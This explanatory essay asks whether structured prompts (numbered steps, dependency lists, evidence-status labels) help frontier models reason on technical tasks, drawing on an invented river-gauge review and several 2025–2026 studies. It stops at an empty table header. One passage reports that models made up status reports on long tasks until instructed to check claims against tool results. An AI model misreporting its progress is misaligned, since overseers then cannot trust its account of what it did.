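# Whether Explicit Logical Scaffolding Helps Frontier Language Models Reason on Complex Technical Tasks

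## What the question means

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A user gives it a request, called the prompt, and it answers by generating text in small pieces called tokens.

People who give frontier language models long technical tasks often take the time to add explicit structure, or logical scaffolding, which is text that spells out the task's steps, dependencies, constraints and evidence states. An evidence state is whether a claim is verified, assumed, contradicted or withdrawn at a given moment. The question is whether the strongest models reason better with this scaffolding than with the same facts in ordinary paragraphs.

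### The strongest models and how they reason

"Frontier model" has an everyday meaning and a legal one. In everyday use it means the most capable models, which in December 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. California law defines it by the amount of computation used in training, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives the threshold as more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), so a model can be among the most capable and still fall outside the law. The everyday sense is more useful here, although it also covers models that outside researchers cannot run experiments on, because companies don't release some of their best work.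 The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) identified three unreleased models in Anthropic's charts, the newest of them well ahead of Fable 5.2.

Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good attempts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), describes this second stage as the one that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

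Earlier chat models tended to answer straight away. Users found they could get better answers by asking for the intermediate steps first, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) explains that this often works because the written steps break the problem into smaller ones and keep the intermediate results available. The paper adds that the steps can still be wrong, or can be a justification made up after the fact. A reasoning model is one that has learned in training to write out long working before it answers, without being asked.

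Kaplan's figures, listed in the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), give a rough idea of how much the later training adds. GPT-4o, a chat model, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On Anthropic's index of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5, a later chat model with a clearly better loss, scored only 137. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is large, but other things changed between these models too, so I would not read it as the exact value of thinking before answering.

 

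Today's models do their reasoning out of sight. OpenAI's developer guide says this takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per answer, which the customer pays for but cannot read. The reasoning effort setting controls how much of it a model does. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them, and some models have a separate "pro" mode that adds further work. Anthropic's *Effort*, the guide for Claude, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", because at a lower level the model still thinks about a hard enough problem, only less. Most Claude models default to "high", but Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to "medium". On Fable 5.2, most of the gain from raising effort is reached by "high", and gains above that level are uneven.

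Users can no longer turn off reasoning in the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set effort to "none", and Anthropic's support pages list thinking as always on for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, although Anthropic's *Steering thinking* adds that at low effort Claude skips it on simple tasks. This affects how to read older experiments on prompt structure, because many compared against a model that answered immediately, and the strongest models no longer offer that baseline on hard tasks. Comparing a structured prompt at "high" effort with a plain one at "medium" can also mislead, because it mostly tests the effect of effort.

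### Four things called scaffolding

Researchers use "scaffolding" to mean at least four different things. Anand and colleagues call reasoning itself "a family of scaffolded behaviors". They warn that results are hard to compare because a reported gain may come from the prompt, retrieved documents or a checking program.

Scaffolding here means explicit structure in the prompt, which can vary widely in detail. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) uses "Scaffolding" for a prompt that adds little more than a request to think step by step and contains no information about the task. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) uses much more detailed prompts, based on patterns found in successful solutions. Each pattern has seven elements, joined by links for "comes next", "contains" and "in parallel with". Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each pattern into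 a prompt with phases, a goal for every element and five concrete actions under each goal. The prompts range from 344 words for story problems to 1,215 for dilemmas. They include more than structure, because the concrete actions also give advice and every prompt requires a fixed answer format.

That last demand belongs to another sense, the required output format, which specifies how the answer must look. For example, the prompt may require valid JSON, a notation of labelled fields that other programs can read. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) uses "scaffold" for a JSON layout with a field for each step. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that such requirements substantially worsened reasoning in open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) but made little or no difference to most recent closed ones. Worse reasoning under a format rule does not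 imply that a list of dependencies in the prompt would also do harm, because the rule adds a requirement for the model to meet, while the list gives it information to use.

The harness is the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and system prompts. System prompts are standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's text. Sources differ on whether "harness" and "scaffolding" mean the same thing. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and output handling, and "harness" for the loop that runs the model, but notes that others divide the terms differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms.

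The confusion matters because harness effects can be very big. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared harnesses, which they call scaffolds, using leaderboard results for 18 models. In the strongest cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Planning prompts are only one item in their list of what a scaffold contains, which also includes file editing, search, memory, calls to other models and voting over repeated attempts, and they say that their data cannot separate the contributions. A search tool brings in facts that the prompt never contained, and repeated attempts use extra computation, so gains from either are not evidence about prompt layout. Someone who read the result under the heading "scaffolding matters" might still conclude that numbered steps in a prompt help a great deal.

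Finally, some systems use an outside logic solver. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025), the language model translates a problem into formal notation, a separate engine does the deduction, and a last step matches the result to one of the answer options. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) does much the same with an established solver called Z3. When such a system beats the model on its own, the natural reading is that the model translates well and the solver reasons well. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) also uses logical symbols, but it puts them in the prompt and leaves the deduction to the model, so it is a test of explicit structure.

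### An engineering change review

An invented example illustrates the difference between plain and structured text. Engineers review a proposed change to a product before they make it. Under NASA's guidance on configuration management, the practice of keeping a product and its records in agreement, the aim is for any change to be beneficial and take effect without adverse consequences.

Suppose a team looks after river-gauge stations, each a sealed box with sensors, a battery and a radio, and wants to fit a newer radio. The change has to meet twelve constraints:

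- C1: the inside of the box stays within the battery's temperature limit.
- C2: the station runs for twelve months between service visits.
- C3: peak current stays within the regulator's rating.
- C4: the box stays watertight.
- C5: the station weighs less than 4 kg.
- C6: the radio keeps to the licensed frequency band.
- C7: the existing antenna fits.
- C8: the current logging software works with it.
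- C9: the change costs less than $400 per station.
- C10: the supplier stocks spares for five years.
- C11: one technician can fit the radio in an hour.
- C12: the maintenance manual is correct before the first installation.

Here is the part of the review that bears on C1, in plain prose:

> We propose to fit a newer radio. The supplier's data sheet gives its average draw as 1.5 watts, but we measured 2.5 watts on the bench, so the measured figure is the one to use. The other electronics draw 3.5 watts, which we have also measured. All of this power turns into heat in the sealed box, and a chamber test showed that the inside temperature rises 3 °C above the outside air for each watt. We assume that the outside air never goes above 40 °C. The inside temperature must not exceed the battery's limit. The design file put that limit at 60 °C, but we withdrew that figure in March, when we changed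 the battery. Tests put the new battery's limit at 55 °C, which is the limit to use.

And here is the same fragment with identifiers, dependencies and status labels:

> - E1. The new radio draws 1.5 W on average (supplier's data sheet). Status: contradicted by E2.
> - E2. The new radio draws 2.5 W on average (bench measurement). Status: verified.
> - E3. The other electronics draw 3.5 W (measurement). Status: verified.
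> - E4. Each watt of heat raises the inside temperature 3 °C above the outside air (chamber test). Status: verified.
> - E5. The outside air never goes above 40 °C. Status: assumed.
> - E6. The battery's limit is 60 °C (design file). Status: withdrawn in March, when we changed the battery.
> - E7. The new battery's limit is 55 °C (test). Status: verified.
> - R1. The heat in the sealed box equals all the power that the new radio and the other electronics draw. Depends on E2, E3.
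> - R2. The highest inside temperature depends on R1, E4, E5.
> - C1. The inside temperature must not exceed the battery's limit. Depends on R2, E7.

The answer takes three lines of arithmetic. The heat is 2.5 + 3.5 = 6 watts, the rise is 6 × 3 = 18 °C, and the hottest the box can get is 40 + 18 = 58 °C. That is over 55 °C, so the change fails.

Relying on either dead claim would reverse this verdict. A reviewer who uses the data sheet's 1.5 watts calculates exactly 55 °C and approves the change. A reviewer who uses the old battery limit compares 58 °C with 60 °C and also approves it. The correct verdict also depends on the assumed air temperature. If someone could show that the air at these sites never exceeds 37 °C, the radio would be acceptable.

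C1 is at the end of a reference chain, a series of items in which each must be looked up or computed from earlier ones. In the full review the chain continues, because the inside temperature affects how fast the battery ages, which affects the service interval in C2. A frontier model should have no trouble with a fragment this small in either form. The interesting case is a review with hundreds of such items, some of which change status halfway through.

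The two versions are meant to carry the same information. A content-matched comparison requires this, and an evaluation built on this example would have to preserve it, which is harder than it looks. If the words "so use the measured 2.5 watts" were removed from the prose, the structured version would have an advantage unrelated to layout, because R1 would still point to the right figure while the prose would leave the reader to choose.

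### Three positions

One position is that explicit structure helps a model use abilities it already has but does not use reliably. For example, a model may be able to check whether a figure is still valid but do so only when the prompt explicitly includes that check in the task.

Others argue that models trained to reason no longer need this structure because they already split problems into steps and check them. On this view, steps written by someone else add little and can interfere with the model's own reasoning.

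Another view is that a plan helps because of the knowledge it contains, whatever its form. Telling the model that the battery changed in March helps because the model has no other source for that fact, and a sentence works as well as a labelled entry.

These views differ first on the roles of content and form. If many reviews like the river-gauge one, all hard enough to cause mistakes, produced the same verdicts in both versions, the layout would have no effect, even if a good plan were much better than no plan. Most everyday comparisons cannot show whether layout matters, because whoever writes out the structure usually adds facts and decisions too.

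They also differ over whether the benefit, if there is one, lies in reasoning or in record-keeping. In a long review, a model is less likely to add 40 and 18 incorrectly than to rely on E6 eighty pages after the team withdrew it. If status labels prevent that, they do so by giving the model a better record to reason from, without making it better at drawing conclusions. Someone could consistently think that numbered steps don't help a reasoning model and still want the labels.

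The answer may also change as models improve. A more capable model might follow a detailed plan more faithfully and so benefit more from it, or it might write an equally good plan for itself and gain nothing from being given one. People also give stronger models longer and harder work, so the benefit could disappear on a review with twelve constraints and reappear on one with two hundred.

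## The case that explicit structure brings out unused ability

The idea that models can do more than they show by default goes back to 2022. Wei and colleagues found that language models did better on math word problems when the prompt first gave a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. This original form of chain-of-thought prompting required someone to write new examples for every kind of task. Kojima and colleagues then got much of the gain without examples by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step". According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this generic sentence often helped less than a hand-written prompt, and chain-of-thought worked only in models above a certain size, though that size has been falling.

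The generic sentence is the best early evidence for this position. It contains no facts about the problem and hardly any advice on solving it, so the model must already have been able to do whatever it did better afterwards. *SignalReasoner* (2026) also takes the result as a sign that a prompt can trigger structured reasoning without teaching it.

Later methods involved more planning. Tree-of-thoughts prompting had a model explore several lines of reasoning and backtrack from bad ones. SELF-DISCOVER, from 2024, had the model build a reasoning structure for the task before solving it.

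*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that writing out steps brought large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic steps more accurately. In the river-gauge review, that would mean writing down "6 watts" before multiplying by 3.

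Developers have since trained models to do this without being asked. According to *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they first fine-tuned models on worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) calls this a shift from "a prompting problem to a training problem". Experiments at the Wharton School found that asking a reasoning model to think step by step now adds little.

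Anyone defending the position today therefore needs a different claim, most plausibly that training has taught models many ways of thinking but not when to use each.

### What successful reasoning looks like

The most detailed evidence for that claim is in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, by researchers at the University of Washington and three other universities. They drew 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science. Four are properties that valid reasoning must maintain, such as logical coherence. Five are controls over one's own thinking, such as choosing a strategy or judging progress. Seven are ways of organising information, such as a sequence, a hierarchy or a chain of causes. The other twelve are operations, including splitting a problem into parts, checking a step and working backwards from the goal.

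Sixteen models solved 10,597 text problems. GPT-4.1 then marked the passages in each trace (the model's written working) that showed each element, and scored the element as absent, partly present or present. For comparison, the researchers also collected 1,346 human traces by recording people thinking aloud as they worked on 30 problems.

Models used nearly all the elements that people used, but often at the wrong moment. On problems that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, 45% of model traces opened by reasoning straight from the known facts towards an answer, but successful traces tended to open by picking out the relevant facts and constraints. When models got the 30 shared problems wrong, they had put 71% less of their reasoning into checking individual steps. Models also checked much less on open-ended problems than on story problems with a definite answer, while people checked almost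 as much on both. The researchers suggest this is because training rewards models on problems whose answers can be verified.

### Turning successful traces into a prompt

To extract an order of work from the traces, the researchers next drew each trace as a graph of linked elements and built one seven-element path for each type of problem. Each path starts with the element most closely associated with success among those that open correct traces, then repeatedly follows the link with the strongest association to an element not yet on the path.

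Their measure of association is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For an element e and success s, it is

NPMI = log[ p(e, s) / (p(e) × p(s)) ] ÷ −log p(e, s)

where p(e, s) is the share of traces that contain the element and are also correct. Suppose that half of all traces contain an element, 60% are correct, and 40% are both. Chance alone would give 30%, so the NPMI is log(0.4/0.3) ÷ −log(0.4), or about 0.31. Zero means no association and 1 means that the two always occur together.

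Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each path into the kind of phased prompt described earlier. The prompt for dilemmas instructs the model to isolate the competing values, then generate and organise possible responses, and finally examine the decisive details and check the whole for consistency.

The researchers tried these prompts on 15 open-weight models, giving each model 50 problems of each of 11 types. They aimed for each sample to contain equal numbers of problems the model had originally got right and wrong. They split the models into three groups of five by overall accuracy. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, when the guidance came before the problem.

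| Type of problem | Strongest five | Middle five | Weakest five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | +5.3 | +1.0 | −3.6 |
| Ill-structured (three types) | +9.7 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
| Dilemmas | +18.8 | +8.0 | +3.2 |
| Design | +2.0 | −3.6 | −6.4 |
| Troubleshooting | +5.2 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| Rule-using | +9.2 | +1.6 | −3.2 |
| Algorithmic | +1.2 | +3.2 | −3.6 |
| Logic puzzles | −4.0 | −6.0 | −7.2 |

For the strongest group, overall accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.3%. The standard errors are 0.9 points for the overall gain, 1.8 for ill-structured problems and 3.7 for dilemmas, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain any of the three gains. In the weakest group, the two smallest models lost 9.5 and 13.1 points.

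These results support a good argument for unused ability. The guidance was the same for every dilemma, so it can't have leaked the answer to any one of them. If a model does better with it, the model must have had the necessary skills and failed to use them. The argument also explains why some models did worse, because following a plan in several phases while solving a problem is itself hard, and a model without the underlying skills gets no benefit from the extra work.

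### How far the result carries

The guidance combined an order of work with advice, such as separating genuine conflicts from those that disappear once the assumptions are clear. The prompt also told the model the type of problem, which another model had identified beforehand. Tests of curated skills (files of written know-how for a model) have found that advice of this sort can help by itself. The experiment compared guidance with no guidance, so the order may have contributed a lot or nothing. Giving the same advice in ordinary paragraphs, or in a shuffled order, would have separated the effect of the order from that of the advice.

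This is a bigger problem for the claim about layout than for the claim about unused ability. Advice on method adds no facts about the case, so a model that improves with it was underperforming without it. But the 9.7 points do not establish that numbered phases work better than prose.

The scoring may also have inflated the gains. Where a problem had no verifiable answer, as with dilemmas, GPT-4.1 marked a response correct if it rated it at least as good as a reference answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the guidance. A prompt in which Sonnet lists what a thorough treatment should cover could make the response resemble Sonnet's own without improving the reasoning. That would inflate scores most on dilemmas, where the largest gain appeared. It is a much weaker explanation for the 7.2-point gain on story problems, which usually have a definite answer.

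The 18.8-point gain also depends on the choice of problems. Across all the dilemmas in the collection, the five strongest models already averaged about 89% without guidance, so they could gain at most about 11 points. The gain could reach 18.8 points only because the test samples contained far more failures than usual. Even so, three of the five models had failed fewer than 25 dilemmas in total, so failures could not have made up half of a 50-problem sample unless some problems were repeated. The improvement in ordinary use should be much smaller.

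"Strongest" here means strongest of the 15 models. The top group was three Qwen3 models, OpenThinker-32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. None of the five was near the frontier in late 2026. The guidance test did not include the full DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate model in the collection at 84%.

The benefit grew with accuracy across the 15 models, but within the top group, the most accurate model, Qwen3-32B, gained the least on ill-structured problems, at 4.0 points. One model's result on 150 problems doesn't establish that the trend reverses, but it is a reason not to predict even larger gains for a frontier model.

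Finally, technical reviews are not much like ill-structured problems, which have unclear goals and no agreed route to a solution. Many of the dilemmas came from contested biomedical and geopolitical claims. The river-gauge review, which involves checking whether 58 °C exceeds 55 °C, is closer to the algorithmic and rule-using types, with some design and troubleshooting if the team has to find a radio that passes. The strongest group's results on those four types are mixed. Scores on rule-using problems, which have fixed rules but several valid routes, rose by 9.2 points, well above the standard error of 2.8. The gains on algorithmic and design problems were smaller than their standard errors, and the troubleshooting gain was only 1.5 times its standard error.

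The researchers' explanation also suggests smaller gains on technical work. If models neglect checking mainly where nobody can recompute the answer, they probably neglect it less on tasks full of numbers and limits, so explicit structure has less unused ability to bring out.

### Listing the constraints

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested constraints more directly in *PRIME*, using N-Queens, a chess puzzle in which the solver places N queens on an N-by-N board so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. They placed all but the last queen and asked for its column. They tested each of seven open-weight models, from 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 200 boards under two prompts, for a total of 2,800 trials. The boards ranged from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12.

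The plain prompt contained the position and an instruction to place the final queen. The structured prompt, about three times as long, contained the three constraints, an instruction to check each candidate column against every queen already on the board, a fixed answer format, and worked examples on small boards. Average accuracy was 37.4% with the plain prompt and 90.0% with the structured one.

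Xu and colleagues also removed one component at a time, for three of the models:

| Prompt | 8B model | 30B model | 120B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full structured prompt | 83.8% | 94.3% | 96.4% |
| Without the checking procedure | 58.9% | 78.6% | 88.3% |
| Without the list of constraints | 65.4% | 85.2% | 91.8% |
| Without the worked examples | 72.1% | 89.7% | 94.1% |
| Without the format rule | 79.2% | 92.1% | 95.7% |
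| Plain prompt | 24.3% | 45.2% | 57.8% |

The instruction to check mattered most, followed by the list of constraints. Measuring the parts separately is more informative than a single before-and-after comparison, and the result fits the idea that models can test a constraint but often don't. Like the guidance for dilemmas, though, the structured prompt added content as well as structure. The plain version didn't state the rules of the puzzle, so the model had to recall them, and nobody tested the same rules and procedure written as a paragraph.

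The task is also easier than it sounds. With one queen left to place, only one column is empty, so a model can find the answer without checking diagonals. Every wrong answer puts the queen in an occupied column. Xu and colleagues nevertheless attributed 80% of the errors to diagonals and only 13% to columns, which makes sense only if they counted errors that clashed on both as diagonal errors. Under the plain prompt, the smallest model scored 24.3%, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

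Scores that low on such a simple task suggest that the models were hardly reasoning at all. So do the response times, which averaged 331 milliseconds with the plain prompt and 518 with the structured one, enough for a short reply but not for extended reasoning. The test is therefore closer to the chain-of-thought experiments of 2022 than to an evaluation of a current reasoning model at high effort.

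Xu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more, which is the opposite of the pattern for the dilemma guidance. The 8-billion-parameter model did gain more percentage points than the 120-billion-parameter one (59.5 against 38.6). But the larger model started higher and could have gained at most 42.2 points, so it closed 91% of its gap to a perfect score, compared with 79% for the smaller model. Which size benefits more depends on the measure, so the study gives little guidance about frontier models.

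The paper's headline improvement, from 26.8% to 93.8% over 86 tasks, comes instead from training and the harness. In the trained system, one agent proposes steps, another checks them and a third decides when to go back. The system makes repeated attempts and takes a vote at the end.

### Spacecraft and conflicting evidence

*AstroMind* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to real technical work. It has 399 questions built from 133 simulated scenarios in which the model has to interpret a spacecraft's behaviour. Of the questions, 66 are about what the spacecraft was trying to do, 241 are about a physical quantity such as its change in speed, and 92 are about how serious a threat it poses. Each scenario combines noisy measurements with written reports that range from official statements to rumours, some of which contradict one another. The model has to decide which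 evidence to rely on, much as the reviewer of the new radio has to choose between the data sheet and the bench test.

The structured prompt, called the Reasoning Loop, has four phases and adds no information about the scenario. The model lists the known quantities and constraints, chooses its formulas before calculating, checks the units at every step, and then checks whether the result is physically plausible, going back if it isn't.

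The results are weaker than the abstract's claim that structured prompts "help consistently". Liu and colleagues tested the Loop on only three models, each with 8 billion parameters. Qwen3 went from 38.1% to 38.5% on intent, a difference of about one question, and from 45.5% to 44.7% on threat. Its median error on physical quantities fell from 5.0% to 1.6%, as one would hope with a prompt that requires unit checks. But those medians cover only the answers from which the scoring system could extract a usable number, which were 85 of 241 without the Loop and 89 with it. Llama-3 improved by almost 10 points on threat assessment, but its median error on quantities stayed above 99%.

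DeepSeek-R1's 8-billion-parameter version seems to have gained the most, but the comparison is unfair because the model had twice as many tokens with the Loop, which must account for some of the improvement. Without the Loop, it often used up its 4,096 tokens before reaching an answer, so it completed only 99 of the 399 questions. With the Loop, it completed 248. Its median error fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but the first figure is based on five answers and the second on 51.

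A language model, DeepSeek-R1, also did some of the scoring. It rated the quality of the reasoning and matched open-ended answers to the official labels. Ordinary code computed the numerical errors, so Qwen3's smaller error on quantities is the most credible gain in the study. Liu and colleagues also tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, the best of which got 68% of the intent questions right, but they did not try the Loop on any of them.

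## The case that stronger models no longer need it

If trained reasoning makes explicit structure unnecessary, as this argument holds, adding structure from outside could either affect only the cost or make the results worse. It could do harm because the model has to reconcile the written steps with its own approach, which may be better.

The first version is well supported when the structure is only a request to think. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times per condition. In one condition, they told the model to answer immediately with no explanation or thinking. In another, the prompt included "Think step by step".

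The three reasoning models barely changed. o3-mini gained 2.9 percentage points, o4-mini gained 3.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. Their answers took 20 to 80% longer. The five models without built-in reasoning gained between 4.4 and 13.5 points.

Meincke and colleagues repeated every question, so they could also measure consistency. With the step-by-step prompt, the share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right all 25 times fell by 13.1 points. That drop matters more than a small change in the average to an engineer who runs a review once and acts on the result.

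The experiment covers only a small range of explicit structure. The prompt "Think step by step" doesn't specify that R1 depends on E2 or that the team has withdrawn E6. The reasoning models tested were also small and dated from early 2025.

### What developers now advise

Anthropic has become wary of detailed instructions. Its *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" and can make the output worse. It adds that a brief instruction now works as well as listing every case. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. For example, the company replaced strict rules about code comments with an instruction to match the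 surrounding code.

The 80% figure is the most concrete in any of this advice, but it is weaker evidence against explicit structure than it seems. Anthropic moved some of the text, including the instructions for code review and verification, into skills that the agent loads when it needs them. A system prompt also applies to every request, so it mostly contains general habits, whereas the structure in the river-gauge review describes one particular task. And if scores stayed the same without the text, that shows the text was unnecessary for those evaluations, not that it was harmful.

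OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives a different reason for caution: GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than earlier models did, but it is also more sensitive to unclear or conflicting ones, which can make it stop work early. OpenAI strongly recommends checking skills and other instruction files for anything that could affect the model's behaviour. This advice resembles Anthropic's, but it implies that a model that follows instructions more faithfully should benefit more from a good plan and be harmed more by a bad one.

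Both companies also recommend structure, sometimes in the same guides:

- Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Fable 5.2, advises numbered steps when their order or completeness matters, and labelled tags to separate the instructions, context and inputs of a complex prompt.
- For long tasks, Anthropic advises telling Fable 5 to check its work at set intervals. It also suggests an instruction to compare every progress claim with an actual tool result and to mark anything not yet verified. In the company's tests, this nearly eliminated made-up status reports.
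- In an older guide for Claude 4, Anthropic recommended a structured format such as JSON for test results and task status, and free text for general progress notes.
- OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 tells developers of coding agents to be explicit about acceptance criteria, expected tests, and when the agent should continue or ask for help.
- OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a general guide that still suggests GPT-5.5 as the default, says that GPT models benefit from more explicit instructions on how to accomplish tasks.

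Apart from that last item, the advice is fairly consistent. The companies recommend including less text about how to work and what style to use, but keeping explicit text about what counts as finished, what the model may do and what it has verified. The status labels in the river-gauge review are the kind of text they would keep. But these guides contain very few measurements, so they are better evidence of what developers believe than of how large any effect is.

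### Frameworks that may have lowered accuracy

Testing the prediction of harm requires a prompt that gives substantial guidance on how to solve the problem. Cázares (2026) ran such a test in *Less Is More*, using a competition in which a model reads two algebraic laws and decides whether the first implies the second for every possible operation on every possible set. For instance, the law that a∗b equals b∗a does not imply that (a∗b)∗c equals a∗(b∗c), because averaging two numbers obeys the first law but breaks the second. One such counterexample is enough to disprove an implication. Proving an implication is much harder, because no number of examples is enough.

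Cázares wrote more than 40 prompts and tested them mainly on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Four of the prompts gave the model a mathematical framework to reason with. The table shows the results for these four on 50 hard problems. The model scored 68% on the same problems with no guidance.

| Framework | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Power-level prior | 70% | +2 |
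| Knowledge-base rewriting | 62% | −6 |
| Semantic invariants | 60% | −8 |
| Tree structure | 58% | −10 |

Cázares writes that all four made the model worse, though the first one came out slightly ahead. In all the extra errors, the model built a plausible argument that satisfied the framework and declared the implication true, even where a small counterexample existed. Structure could plausibly do harm this way, since it gives the model an easier standard to meet than the real one.

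These scores are weak evidence because each comes from only 50 problems and has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of the drops is reliable alone. The size of the drops also depends on the choice of baseline. On a larger set of 400 hard problems, the model scored 59.75% with no guidance, about the same as with the three frameworks that appeared to hurt it.

Cázares's best prompt had the model check for an easy type of true implication before looking for counterexamples in a table. The model reached 79.25% on the 400 problems, a gain of 19.5 points. The gain did not carry over to the competition's official benchmark, where the model scored 55.5% with the prompt and 56.3% without one. Cázares suspects that the first check made the model settle on "true" before considering any counterexamples.

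### Early commitment and separate phases

Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, deliberately tested the effect of early commitment, along with three other ways of organising the work. The questions use Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of competition, in which two firms choose a location and a price, and each customer goes to whichever firm has the lower total of price and travel cost. In Singh's version, two cafés compete for 1,000 tourists spread evenly over a square. In five of the eight questions, the language model must work forward from given facts, for example to predict what happens to prices when one café moves closer to the other. In the other three, it must work back from observed results to a hidden cause, such as the rival's costs.

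Singh compared GPT-4.1-mini, which answers without reasoning first, with GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model. Each model answered the questions with no added instruction and with each of these:

- Commitment: state the analytical framework and commit to it before solving.
- Contradiction detection: find and resolve contradictions in the reasoning.
- Separation: state the principles, then make predictions from them, then decide.
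- Stress test: argue against the conclusion, then defend or revise it.

Three wordings of every question, each repeated three times, gave 720 answers. GPT-5.2 marked the conclusion and the reasoning of each answer from 0 to 10, and Singh averaged the two marks. Singh also marked 180 of the answers by hand and gave the same mark on 176. With no added instruction, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 6.25 and GPT-5-mini 6.55. The table shows the change from those scores.

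| Instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| Contradiction detection | −0.27 | −0.76 |
| Separation | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Stress test | −0.57 | −1.47 |

The commitment instruction helped the model that doesn't reason before answering and hurt GPT-5-mini, which does. The separation instruction had the opposite effect. The difference in effect between the models is statistically significant for both instructions (p = 0.040 for commitment and p = 0.002 for separation). It is less certain that separation helps GPT-5-mini, because the model's scores rose on six of the eight questions but the average gain is only about 1.8 times its standard error.

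Singh argues that an instruction should supply what a model lacks and not duplicate what it already does. On this account, GPT-4.1-mini has no way of settling on an approach before it writes, and commitment gives it one. GPT-5-mini already settles on an approach in its hidden reasoning, so a second, forced commitment gets in the way, while separation organises the reasoning without repeating it. But this explanation came after the results. Someone could just as easily have guessed that GPT-5-mini already states principles before applying them, and predicted that separation would be redundant. Without an independent way to find out what a model already does, no one can use the rule to choose a structure.

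One of Singh's supporting results is weaker than it sounds. On the three questions that require reasoning back to a cause, GPT-5.2 also judged whether each answer named the right principle and whether it applied the principle correctly. Singh reports that separation fully closed the gap between the two for GPT-5-mini, because both rates were 25.9%, compared with 37.0% and 18.5% with no instruction. Each condition had 27 answers, so two more answers applied the principle correctly (seven, up from five), but three fewer named the right one (seven, down from ten). GPT-5.2 still found a gap in four of the 27 answers.

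The largest effect in the study was the drop in scores after the stress test, which was greatest on the questions the models had found easiest. On the easiest question, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 9.61 to 7.14. Models seem prone to abandon a correct answer when asked to attack it. This fits Anthropic's Fable 5 guide, which recommends having a separate agent with a fresh context check the work rather than relying on self-criticism.

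None of the four instructions adds facts about the cafés, so this is a better test than most of how to organise work. It is also very small, since Singh used only eight questions on one topic and two small models from one company. The two models differ in more than whether they reason first. Every prompt, including the one with no added instruction, required an answer in JSON, often with fields for a step-by-step derivation, so even the baseline imposed some structure.

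### Does the benefit shrink as models improve?

If training makes outside structure unnecessary, the best models should gain least from it. Starace (2026) preregistered roughly this prediction in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Starace uses "scaffolds" to mean harnesses, so the study tests planning built into software and bears only indirectly on structure in a prompt. GAIA is a benchmark whose tasks involve searching the web, reading files and combining what the model finds. Five models attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, three times each, in three harnesses.

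The simplest harness, ReAct, has the model alternate between thinking and using tools. In the planner-actor-rater harness, one role plans, another acts, and a third judges the answer and can send it back. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, and then a new call to the same model carries it out.

The table leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. Each gap is the difference, in points, between a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses.

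| Model | ReAct, Level 2 | Planner-actor-rater, Level 2 | Planner-then-executor, Level 2 | Gap, Level 2 | Gap, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
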